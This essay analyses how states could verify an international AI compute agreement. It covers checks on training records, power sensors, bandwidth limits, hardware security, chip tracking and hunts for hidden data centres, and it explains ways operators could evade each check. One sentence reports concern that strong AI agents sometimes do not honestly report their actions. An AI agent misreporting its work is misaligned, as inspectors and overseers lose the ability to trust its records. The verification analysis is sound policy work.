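If 1% of records are false, 300 random checks have a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one false record. The total number of records hardly matters, so a data centre with a billion records needs about as many checks as one with a hundred thousand. Smaller frauds require more checks. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of catching false reporting of 0.1% of records.

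Deterrence may require even fewer checks. In the first example of the cheating model, a 34% chance of getting caught was enough to deter cheating, and 42 checks provide that chance when 1% of records are false.

The formula holds only if inspectors recognise a false record whenever they re-run one. If they recognise only half of them, 300 checks succeed 78% of the time. False records are hard to recognise because honest results don't match exactly either. Chips round numbers and may add them in a different order on a second run, so inspectors have to allow a margin of error, which a forger can exploit. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes replaying checkpoints as a method that takes little computation but gives a statistical guarantee rather than a cryptographic one. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing it, would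 give a firmer guarantee but take far more computation.

Cheats can also put all their hidden work into a few records. If one of 10,000 records is false, checking 300 at random will find it only 3% of the time, even if that record covers a month of training. Inspectors should therefore pick chip-hours at random and check whichever job was running, which makes large jobs much more likely to be checked than small ones.

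### Measuring the chips from outside

Sampling can't reveal work that the operator left out of its records, but a power meter might, because all computation uses electricity. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that a dishonest operator could still hide a great deal of work from a perfect meter, because the energy that an operation needs varies with the kind of calculation, and the operator chooses the calculation. In measurements on Nvidia A100 chips, the hidden work could equal at least 41% of the machine's capacity. When inspectors could also re-run the declared work under known conditions, the share that could be hidden fell to 5.9% in the best case.

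That share is a fraction of peak capacity, so it is larger than it looks. If it also applied to the 10,000 chips in the earlier example, the operator could hide about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, three times the gap calculated there.

A sensor may do better at showing what kind of work a chip does. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the electric current of one Nvidia H200 chip during permitted work and trained a detector to raise an alarm when the current differed. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary use, typically within three seconds, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But if the operator had corrupted the original recordings, the detector could miss hidden training and give no sign that anything was wrong. The experiment used a single chip and a tiny model. At the same rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips would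 produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would need a way to combine the signals.

### Limiting the data links

Inspectors could make large training runs impractical instead of finding out what the chips do. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into "pods" of perhaps 128 chips. The chips in a pod would exchange data at full speed, but the pod's link to the outside would be just fast enough to carry the text that users send and receive.

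Training needs a far faster link than text does. Suppose a model has a trillion connections, and each pod has to send two bytes for each of them after a training step, or two terabytes in total. At one megabyte a second, which is plenty for text, a single step would take 23 days.

The method needs no access to code or weights, so it reveals less than most of the other checks. Scher and Thiergart think it needs only small changes to existing technology, along with physical access and monitoring. However, researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication, for example by compressing the data or sending it less often, and this weakens the method. A single pod can also do a fair amount of training alone. At 40% of capacity, a pod of 128 H100s would take about seven and a half months to reach the MIRI treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, although it would need 62 years for a frontier run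 of 2025. A treaty with a lower limit would therefore need smaller pods.

### Tamper-resistant hardware

AI chips could do some of the inspectors' work continuously if engineers built checks into them. Each chip would start only with approved basic software and would sign a certificate for each job, stating which code and data it used. Baker and colleagues think this would reveal more about a chip's work than any outside device. Some AI chips already have related features, which the UK AI Security Institute has piloted with Anthropic. But today's security measures are inadequate against a hostile government that owns the building. Baker and colleagues note that a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020. A flaw in a chip's physical design can't be patched, so the chips would have to be replaced, and replacing just four million H100s would cost about $120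 billion.

A separate device attached to the server avoids some of these problems. It could compare the contents of the chip's memory with the declared job and control which other chips it exchanges data with. Such a device can use older, simpler circuits than an AI chip, so both countries could watch a factory make it and take samples apart. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that one design could be ready in under two years and would fit existing chips. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install some devices outside the chip within several months of focused work. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a MIRI working paper, also describes equipment meant to be installed quickly in existing data centres. It proposes cable taps, physical monitoring and repeating computations on separate machines, to avoid depending on any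 chip that both sides must trust.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. For example, counters built into chips to track their operations might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Ansari also proposes that, instead of perfect security, it is enough that nobody can open a device without leaving a trace, provided inspectors visit regularly. The IAEA relies on the same principle.

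Some designs would let inspectors disable chips remotely, and the MIRI treaty provides for this. This would make enforcement much faster, but it would also give a rival the means to shut down a country's data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any shutdown.

### Interviewing staff

A large training run involves many people. OpenAI named 287 contributors in its paper on GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 for Gemini. These counts exclude most of the people who build and maintain the data centres. Inspectors could ask all these people separately about their work and compare the answers. Baker and colleagues also suggest letting employees read parts of their employer's declarations in confidence and meet inspectors regularly in person, so that anyone who spots a lie can easily report it. Rewards and anonymity might encourage reporting.

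Countries could start gathering information from staff very quickly, and staff may know about violations of any kind, including attempts to fool the other checks. But nobody can say how well this would work against a determined government. Thousands of people worked in the Soviet biological weapons programme, yet its true size stayed secret until a defector revealed it. A government could also restrict a secret project to a small group of loyal people and watch them closely, and the group could be even smaller as AI takes over more of the research.

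### Does new hardware have to come first?

Baker and colleagues combine these methods into six largely independent layers of verification. One layer relies on security features in the chips, one on network taps and one on sensors such as power meters, together with re-running. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies. In principle, a full version of any layer could verify an agreement alone, so a cheat would have to defeat all six. But they expect that a determined state could get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The human layers could provide some assurance much sooner.

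Harack and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative give a more definite timeline. They judge that countries can't verify rules on data-centre computation today, but could after about five years of serious effort, and perhaps sooner. They make several pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will learn to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. Their plan needs the neutral data centre and either the security features of existing chips or new devices in the network. They are wary of relying on people, and would use interviews and similar methods mainly to support the technical checks.

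AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that an agreement does not have to wait for new technology. It proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which the United States and China would place inspectors inside each other's frontier laboratories and data centres. The inspectors would resemble embedded evaluators, except that they would come from the rival country. They could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but not change anything. According to the article, most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes, so much of the monitoring system exists. Inspectors could have AI agents search the records, and could then question people about anything odd.

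An obvious objection to inspections is that the inspectors would learn how to build the other side's best models. AI Frontiers argues that they would learn little their governments couldn't get anyway, since employees change jobs, companies share discoveries on internal chat, and state hackers and spies are very hard to keep out. This may well be true of general methods, but the argument is weaker for a country that has just spent heavily on security, and intelligence agencies rarely disclose a secret just because it might be stolen.

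AI Frontiers also points out that American and Russian inspectors counted nuclear warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades. But an inspector who reads a laboratory's work logs sees the design, whereas the warheads could stay covered during the count, and counting them didn't teach an inspector how to make a better one.

This disagreement is more about what governments will tolerate than about what inspectors could find. Scher and Thiergart note that more access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. A frightened government might accept whole-lab inspection for a year, but would probably want something less revealing for a decade. AI Frontiers itself expects the two countries to develop more sophisticated methods during the slowdown. It may therefore be sensible to rely on human inspectors first and devices later, provided that work on the devices starts before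 anyone needs them.

### Showing enough without showing too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) examines this problem in other kinds of arms control. It argues that countries rarely limit their weapons because inspectors who could confirm that a country is honest would also see where its bases are weak. Fear of cheating can't by itself explain the rarity, the paper argues, because a country could dispel that fear by opening its bases. Monitoring has to reveal enough to reassure the other side without giving it an advantage in a war or an arms race, and sometimes no level of monitoring does both.

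Their model has one country that might secretly arm and another that watches it. When the first country keeps its facilities closed, a deal can hold only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

In each period, τ is the chance that spies and satellites detect an attempt to arm, and λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds. S is the total that both countries save by avoiding conflict or an arms race, G is what the cheat gains if it succeeds, and k is the cost of trying. The factor δ, slightly below 1, discounts the future. The left side is the reward a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

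With the invented values λ = 0.1, S = 20, G = 100 and k = 1, and δ close to 1, the deal holds if the chance of detecting cheating, τ, is at least 39%. Suppose intelligence agencies alone would detect cheating only 20% of the time. Inspections might raise that to 60%, which would be enough. But if the inspectors learn so much that their own country expects to gain more from an attack than from the deal, that country will break it.

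The deal also depends on how fast a cheater can arm. If λ rises to 0.3, the deal fails even when detection is certain, because cheating too often succeeds before anyone can respond. Coe and Vaynman assume that arming is slow, which may not hold for AI development with a short breakout time.

They find the same conflict in three historical cases. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections because it believed the United States would use what they revealed to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the world that Iraq had given up its weapons programmes, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not trust Germany without inspections. The most successful agreement of that period limited the construction of large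 warships, which spies could count from outside. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor without entering the other's territory.

A data centre is a difficult case by this standard. It is large and easy to find, like a missile silo, but its activity is as hard to interpret as a vaccine plant's, because the same chips may serve customers and an intelligence agency on the same day.

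### When a better check makes matters worse

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an article for War on the Rocks, argues that in AI, fear of espionage and doubt about compliance make each other worse. A country that fears espionage restricts what inspectors may see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country cite that doubt to demand stricter proof, which requires more intrusive inspections and so increases the fear of espionage. Better AI speeds up this cycle, because a system that can detect a forbidden training run in a large set of data can also reveal how a laboratory schedules its experiments. The inspected country also has to consider what future AI systems might extract from data that inspectors store today.

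Daley's main example is the nuclear test ban. In early 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and Washington asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not findings from seismology. The two governments avoided settling the question that year by leaving underground tests out of the treaty.

The experiments with power meters fit this argument well. Inspectors needed more access, including the ability to re-run the operator's work, to cut the possible hidden work from at least 41% of capacity to 5.9%. The limit on data links is a partial exception, since inspectors don't need to see any code for it to reduce what a cheat can do.

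Others are more hopeful that technology can ease the conflict. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argued that new tools could make agreements credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. Hashes and a neutral data centre would protect those secrets by releasing only the final verdict. Amodo, which has an interest in the matter because it works on such tools, makes a similar case in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The nuclear field tried this idea in the late 1990s, when the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed prototype instruments that measured the plutonium in a weapon part but showed inspectors only a green or red light. The instruments worked in demonstrations, but no treaty ever used them.

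Daley accepts part of this and asks for "filterability", meaning that the inspected country could check for itself what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He considers it still conjecture whether monitoring of AI chips can meet this standard against a hostile state. He also recommends that experts from both sides test the equipment together before negotiators take fixed positions, so that opponents can't keep inventing new technical doubts. Seismologists did this for two decades before the comprehensive test ban treaty of 1996, a pace far too slow for AI. Researchers have begun some of this work. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that more than 100 people met in May to discuss how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without full access to them.

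Domestic politics can also break the cycle. In a book on arms control between adversaries, Vaynman finds that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, sometimes makes an agreement possible. Rivals that had expected each other to cheat may then take a calculated risk on intensive inspections. The Soviet Union resisted such inspections for decades before accepting them under Mikhail Gorbachev in the 1987 missile treaty. Even then, American inspectors stationed outside a Soviet missile factory could weigh and scan vehicles leaving it but could not go in.

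### Research and small training runs

The technical checks work best against the largest training runs. Baker and colleagues limit their study to projects that use thousands of chips over several months, because smaller projects can fall within the margin of error. In the first example, the 5 × 10²³ FLOP that inspectors could not account for would be enough for about 50 training runs of 10²² FLOP each. None of these runs would produce a frontier model, but together they could show which of 50 new ideas is worth using in the next large run.

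Inspectors could lower their limits, but each reduction would bring more sites and people under inspection. A rule that covers clusters of 16 chips would apply to universities, hospitals and small companies, many of which have good reasons to keep their data private. Small projects are also harder to catch through interviews, because only five people might know about an experiment, compared with a thousand for a frontier run.

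Post-training is also hard to detect, because the chips spend much of their time generating answers, just as they do for customers. The answers are text, which can pass through the limited data links. Adjusting the weights looks more like training, so sensors might detect it, but it can be done later and at another site.

Chips provide only part of the evidence needed to verify a ban on research, because the first test of a new idea may fit on a single machine. Whole-lab inspection has an advantage over hardware monitoring here, since inspectors can read work logs and ask researchers what an experiment is for, which a power meter cannot show. AI Frontiers suggests that inspectors start with the jobs that use the most compute, check whether these are for capabilities research, and limit how long AI agents may work on their own. Judging an experiment's purpose would still be difficult, because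 work that makes a model more reliable often makes it more capable as well.

Automating research may make compliance easier to check in some ways and harder in others. Human researchers can agree on something in conversation and write nothing down, whereas an AI agent usually leaves a record of every command it runs. If a laboratory hands its research to agents, the resulting records will be far too long for people to read, but other AI systems could read them. Inspectors could rely on those records only if the agents report honestly what they are doing, and staff at OpenAI and Anthropic already worry that their strongest models sometimes don't.

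## Finding undeclared development

In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites about twice a year and found nothing seriously wrong, while Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the research took place at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, in the same complex the inspectors visited but in buildings they had no right to enter because Iraq had not declared them. The main enrichment plant was at Tarmiya, which American aircraft bombed in the 1991 Gulf War without knowing what it was for. The programme employed thousands of people, but the world learned about it only after Iraq's defeat, from a defector and much more intrusive inspections.

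The inspectors had correctly confirmed that Iraq's known uranium was where Iraq said it was. Inspectors at declared data centres could likewise be right about the chips there and still miss a secret project. To rule one out, they would also have to establish that the owner has declared all its chips, which *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) calls completeness. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that checking completeness will be the first part of verification to fail, because hidden sites become harder to find as AI development needs fewer chips, while chips in a monitored building remain easy to watch.

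### How large a hidden site has to be

A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips draws about 130 MW, so one of 5,000 draws about 6.5 MW. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second:

5,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second

10²⁵ FLOP ÷ (2 × 10¹⁸) = 5 million seconds, or about 58 days

That is a tenth of a 2025 frontier training run, but ten times the MIRI treaty's ceiling.

Newer chips need less power for the same work. By Parshall's figures, a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips does the work of about 18 H100s and has a rated power of 14.3 kW. About 2,200 B200s could therefore replace the 5,000 H100s, drawing 4 MW instead of 6.5 MW. With the full 6.5 MW, B200s would finish the same run in 35 days. Parshall estimates that cooling adds 30% to 110% to these power figures at small sites.

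Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. A site of 4 to 6.5 MW would probably be one of a few thousand of similar size. China alone had built or announced more than 250 AI data centres by mid-2024, according to a report described by George Washington University. Inspectors could visit a few thousand buildings if they had to, but these are only the known data centres, and a government would be very unlikely to disclose a secret one.

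| Evidence | What it can reveal | False alarms | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales records | New chips that never reach a declared site | Lost, faulty or honestly resold chips | Chips sold before tracking began; secret production |
| Satellite and heat images | Sites above about 10 MW | Other buildings with heavy cooling | Small or well-concealed sites |
| Electricity records | Steady loads, day and night | Cryptocurrency mines, cold stores, some factories | Loads behind a larger customer's meter; off-grid power; false records |
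| Data-centre suppliers | Unexplained orders for cooling and power equipment | Ordinary data centres | Old stock and domestic suppliers |
| Intelligence | Plans, places and people | Ambiguous or planted information | Small, disciplined projects |
| Whistleblowers | Violations of any kind | Grudges and hopes of a reward | Projects with few or frightened insiders |
| Challenge inspections | Whether a suspected site contains AI chips | Few, but a wasted visit has a political cost | Sites that nobody suspects |

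### Satellite and heat images

A country can use satellite images to look for undeclared data centres in another country without its permission. Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and above 5 to 10 MW operators usually remove it with cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 10,000 H100 chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out in the images.

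The same method soon fails as sites get smaller. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or a hotel, and 100 fit in a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. In a test cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, a program that looks for data centres in satellite images recognised every one above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. Four buildings are a tiny sample, though, and intelligence agencies may do better with their own cameras and analysts.

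Epoch AI looks for large data centres in news reports, permits and company documents, then confirms them with satellite images. The images are valuable because they don't depend on what companies choose to publish, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. But in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI warns that it may never hear of some obscure sites, and that those under 100 MW could add up to a lot of computing. Even at a known site, Epoch AI's estimate of cooling capacity can be half or double the true figure.

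Infrared images show heat, which *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) considers hard to mask. But the images do not show what produces the heat, and factories and power plants are hot too. Water also hides heat well. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that infrared images would work only for submerged sites in very shallow or calm water. It suggests listening for such sites with underwater microphones, and adds that other countries might still notice the ships that maintain them.

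### Electricity use

Electricity records can reveal much smaller sites than satellites can. Parshall calculates that 16 H100s, the most that the MIRI treaty lets anyone keep without registration, draw about 26 kW with cooling, as much as 20 American homes use. They also draw it all night, when most businesses use little. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged more than 50 kW, only six used power as steadily.

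The number of false alarms this would cause is uncertain. The United States has about 492,000 commercial buildings of that size. If the sample is typical, nearly 4,000 of them would look suspicious, but in a simulation of the whole American building stock, about eight did. Inspectors could visit all the suspicious buildings in either case.

Utilities already search for hidden electricity use. In the early 2010s cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 GWh a year, at some 4,000 sites by Parshall's estimate. The utility compared the electricity entering each part of the network with the amount recorded on customers' meters, and cut theft by more than 80%. Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers who averaged over 3.8 kW, and a civil liberties group has sued over this. An AI treaty that relied on household meters would provoke the same objection, but a cluster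 of 16 H100s uses so much power that inspectors could mostly ignore homes.

A cluster that shares a meter with a much larger customer is harder to find. Parshall estimates that 235,000 American sites use enough electricity to obscure a cluster of 16 H100s, and asks how many of them inspectors would have to visit at random. If they visit a share f of the sites and the secret project occupies n of them, the chance of missing them all is about

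(1 − f)ⁿ

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, spread over two years, would need about 130 of these clusters. Fewer than 3,000 visits a year would then have a 95% chance of finding at least one. This is manageable, since the American workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year. But a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need only 13 clusters, so inspectors would have to make 24,000 visits a year for the same chance. At the MIRI treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴, they would have to make about 90,000 a year, which would cover more than three-quarters of the candidate sites in two years. Random visits are therefore a poor way to enforce MIRI's limit, although they are a good defence against a secret frontier run.

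Parshall also assumes that inspectors recognise a hidden cluster whenever they visit one, that the cluster uses power from the public grid, and that nobody has falsified the grid data. The last assumption is reasonable when a government is policing its own companies. But a government hiding a project from a rival may also control the utility, so the rival would want its own meters on the network.

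### Why MIRI's researchers would rather track chips

Developers may eventually not need a large building. In distributed training, they train one AI system across several data centres. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, then exchanges a compressed summary of the changes with the others. The sites communicate far less than chips in an ordinary training run do, but some of the computation is wasted because the copies diverge between exchanges.

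*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) uses a model to show that a developer could exceed proposed legal limits using only clusters too small to require registration. This was possible even under the limits proposed by MIRI, where Rahman works, though the largest runs would be extremely expensive. The model extrapolates from published experiments to larger scales, so the costs are uncertain. Rahman recommends limiting a cluster's memory as well as its speed, together with chip registries, financial investigations, whistleblowers and inspections. Ansari warns that frontier training could become harder to detect physically within a decade, and cites the sceptic Milton Mueller, who argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governments could control it only by controlling all distributed computing.

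Better chips and algorithms would let a hidden site use even less power. Scher and Thiergart use growth factors of 1.6 a year for the work a chip does per watt and 3 a year for the efficiency of algorithms. At those rates, the power needed to train a model of a given ability falls almost fivefold each year. A 6.5 MW site could be replaced by one of 1.4 MW after a year and one of less than 0.3 MW after two. A pause should slow these improvements. For a MIRI-style treaty, Rahman assumes that algorithms would still improve by about 50% a year. If chips didn't improve, a 2.9 MW site would then be enough after two years.

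Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres. A state could probably hide a site with 5,000 chips, and 20 such sites could do the work of one with 100,000. Even if splitting the chips up cost 30% more, they argue, a government determined to break a treaty could afford it. Data centres are also an imprecise target, because more than 80% of the electricity they used in 2024 went to work other than AI. Some run classified government networks, and no country wants foreigners inspecting those sites. Chips come from a few factories, where inspectors could count them before anyone could hide them.

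The nuclear inspectors in Iraq also tracked material rather than searching for buildings. They missed the programme because Iraq was working with uranium they did not know about. Chip tracking has the same weakness, since it can miss chips made before the tracking begins and chips from a factory it does not cover.

### The chips nobody has located

Epoch AI has traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, but its catalogue of data centres accounts for only 15% of the total. Knowing the owner helps because an inspector can ask a company such as Microsoft where its chips are. Of the other 4.5 million chips, 1.1 million belong to unidentified owners in China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would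 leave about a million untraced.

A million chips could complete a 2025 frontier training run in three days if they were all H100s. But they would draw 1.3 GW, as much as a large nuclear reactor produces, and there is no reason to think one organisation has them all. A million chips is therefore a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to conceal even 100,000 chips in one place, though they can't rule it out.

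Smuggling is the best evidence of how badly sales records can fail. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power. A twentieth of that could complete a 2025 frontier run in about three months.

Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. The first starts from indictments and news reports, which describe nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that smugglers allegedly diverted or that have gone missing. In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia could account for some 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI then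 guessed what share of all smuggling appears in such reports, with a median of 25% and a range of 10 to 80%. The second method multiplies the number of dealers in China by the amount each sells. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000. The similar results are somewhat reassuring, but both methods rely partly on the same news reports, courts have not tested most of the allegations, and some of the missing chips may never have reached China.

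Smuggled chips are not necessarily part of a secret government project. Epoch AI notes that selling them is legal inside China, and many of the buyers are probably ordinary companies. Under an agreement, the Chinese government could declare these chips if it knows where they are. But American officials would have no sales records to check the declaration against, and Chinese companies might not want to admit to their own government, let alone Washington, how they got the chips.

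Chips can go untracked even when nobody smuggles them. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, wrote in June that nobody knew how many restricted chips Chinese companies had bought through subsidiaries abroad. Orders from Southeast Asia, where many of those subsidiaries are, had surged over the previous year. The US Commerce Department let companies that had bought the chips without a licence keep using them for the time being. The November rules are meant to stop this kind of use, but they aren't enough on their own to trace chips sold earlier. The department's export-control bureau, BIS, also issues guidance to help companies recognise diversion schemes.

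American companies have no sales records for the chips China produces itself. Huawei designs the best-known Chinese AI chips, and SMIC, a partly state-owned company in Shanghai, manufactures many of them. An agreement would need inspectors inside SMIC's factories, just as China would want them inside TSMC's. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for frontier chips infeasible today because it would be too large and complex. It is more likely that a known factory would produce more chips than it reports. Inspectors would have to compare its output with its purchases of silicon wafers and high-bandwidth memory. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, only three companies make this memory, and none of them is Chinese. The check will become weaker as Chinese companies learn to make it.

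Chip tracking would therefore be very good at limiting how fast a secret project could grow, but much worse at showing that no such project exists. Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring data centre construction as well.

### Suppliers, spies and insiders

A data centre also needs transformers, backup generators, chillers and network equipment. Wasil and colleagues suggest searching customs records for imports that a country's declared sites can't explain, and bank records for suspicious payments. American diplomats already check some buyers of exported weapons before and after delivery. In March 1990, British customs officers at Heathrow seized capacitors suitable for nuclear detonators on their way to Iraq, after the American manufacturer reported the order. The seizure showed governments that Iraq wanted a bomb, but didn't reveal its plant at Tarmiya. Similar searches for AI development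 would produce many more false alarms, because hospitals, banks and ordinary data centres buy the same chillers and generators.

Intelligence agencies can intercept messages, break into computers and recruit people inside a project. A halt in publishing can also reveal secret work. In early 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. An agency could watch for well-known AI researchers who leave their jobs and stop publishing. This clue would be less useful than it was in 1942, because the leading AI companies already publish little about their methods and a pause would send many researchers into other work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes 28 mechanisms, whose aims include identifying covert projects.

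Intelligence can also be wrong. In 1998 American agencies suspected that North Korea was building a secret nuclear facility under a mountain at Kumchang-ri. After months of negotiation, American inspectors went there in May 1999 and found a large complex of empty tunnels. Even accurate intelligence may not convince other countries. Baker and colleagues point out that third parties have trouble verifying it, and an agency that explains how it knows something may lose its source.

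A whistleblower can reveal what a building is used for, which a satellite can't. In 1986 the technician Mordechai Vanunu gave a British newspaper photographs from inside Israel's secret nuclear plant. Israeli agents then abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison. As a model for rewards, Wasil and colleagues cite the American financial regulator, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Three people shared $83 million for exposing how the bank Merrill Lynch misused its customers' funds. But such payments could attract false reports, and even a large reward may not persuade someone whose family lives under the government they would expose.

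The chance that someone reveals a secret project depends heavily on how many people know about it. Suppose each insider has a 0.5% chance a year of telling someone, independently of the others. With 200 insiders, the chance that at least one talks within a year is 63%, but with 20 it is under 10%. The 0.5% is invented, and insiders' decisions are not really independent because they influence and watch each other. Spreading training over many sites makes a project harder to photograph but gives more people a chance to report it. Parshall estimates that each cluster of 16 chips needs a hands-on repair about once a year, and that electricians, internet providers and building staff might also notice something unusual.

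### The right to look elsewhere

A tip or a suspicious electricity bill is of limited use unless somebody can visit the site. After the discovery of undeclared nuclear work in Iraq, the IAEA's board confirmed in 1992 that the agency could request special inspections of undeclared places. In 1993 the agency asked to see two sites in North Korea, which refused and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The inspectors did not get access, but the request was still useful because other governments learned a good deal from the refusal.

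In 1997 the IAEA adopted a broader remedy, the Additional Protocol. A country that accepts it declares much more than its nuclear material, including uranium mines, some research, and factories that make parts for enrichment machines. Inspectors can visit places related to nuclear work, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours' if they are already at the site. They can also wipe surfaces and test the dust for traces of enriched uranium. More than 140 countries have brought the protocol into force. But it is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

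An AI agreement could copy most of this. Countries would declare their chip factories, memory suppliers and stocks of unused chips as well as their data centres, so a secret project would have to be consistent with several sets of records. But inspectors would have no equivalent of the dust test. Uranium particles can remain in a building years after the work has stopped, whereas a chip that has trained a forbidden model looks like any other. Inspectors would have to arrive while the chips were still there, or find records or people that revealed the project. Short-notice inspections therefore matter even more for AI than for nuclear work.

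Countries may also hesitate to use such powers. The Chemical Weapons Convention has let any member demand a challenge inspection of another since 1997, but no country is known to have done so. Governments may fear being embarrassed if inspectors find nothing, or being inspected in return. A fixed number of yearly visits that need no accusation would reduce this problem, as would random visits of the kind Parshall proposes.

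### How likely is detection?

Published estimates give some idea of the chance of detection, but they are not directly comparable. Parshall's 95% is a target that the inspections are designed to meet, and it depends on grid data being reported honestly. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that a combination of methods would make it "highly unlikely" that an illicit distributed training operation could stay secret, but this is a judgement by supporters of the treaty rather than a measured rate.

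The AI Futures Project estimated that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. A reader quotes this estimate in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*. The estimate assumes that China starts a year before the deal and that both governments act competently, and it leaves out the chance that someone discovers the covert project later. The group says that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

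Applied to today's 20.2 million chips, that range is about 20,000 to 280,000 chips. If they were H100s, even 20,000 could complete a 2025 frontier run in under five months. Rodriguez and Cox summarise the argument that a covert project could not keep pace under Plan A, because open development continues with about 99% of the world's compute. Under a complete halt, even a slow project could eventually take the lead, so a strict pause needs a much better search than a managed slowdown does.

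Several imperfect detection methods can work well together. If satellites, electricity records and insiders each had an independent 30% chance of exposing a project, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 66%. That is well above the 34% that deters cheating in the first example of the cheating model. In practice the chances are not independent, because a government careful enough to defeat one method will probably have thought about the others.

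None of these estimates covers how long detection would take, and the nuclear record is discouraging. Iraq's enrichment programme ran for most of a decade before the Gulf War exposed it, while the hidden site with 5,000 H100s would need only 58 days for its training run. However, a government would first have to collect the chips, prepare a building and recruit staff, which could easily take a year. Sales records, suppliers and insiders can expose a project during that time. Satellite images can too if the site is large, but electricity records will show little until the chips are running.

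## What happens when cheating is suspected

In July 1983 American intelligence discovered that the Soviet Union was building a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. A 1972 treaty allowed early-warning radars only at the edge of a country, facing outwards, because one deep inland could help to run a forbidden missile defence. For six years Soviet officials said the radar was for tracking spacecraft. In October 1989 they admitted that it violated the treaty and agreed to tear it down. The treaty survived the dispute partly because one unfinished radar could not have given the Soviet Union a decisive advantage in the meantime.

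A secret AI project might take only months, so governments would have to respond much faster. Much of the research on verification covers how to detect cheating but not how to respond to it, a limit Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge in their own study.

### From suspicion to finding

Evidence of cheating could usually have an innocent explanation too. Suppose American analysts notice that a military site in western China has begun drawing 6 MW day and night. The site could hold a hidden AI cluster or an ordinary government network. The simplest next step is to ask China. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union set up a private commission for such questions. A year later, American analysts saw what looked like extra missile silos at Soviet bases. Soviet officials explained that these were launch control bunkers, and later intelligence confirmed this.

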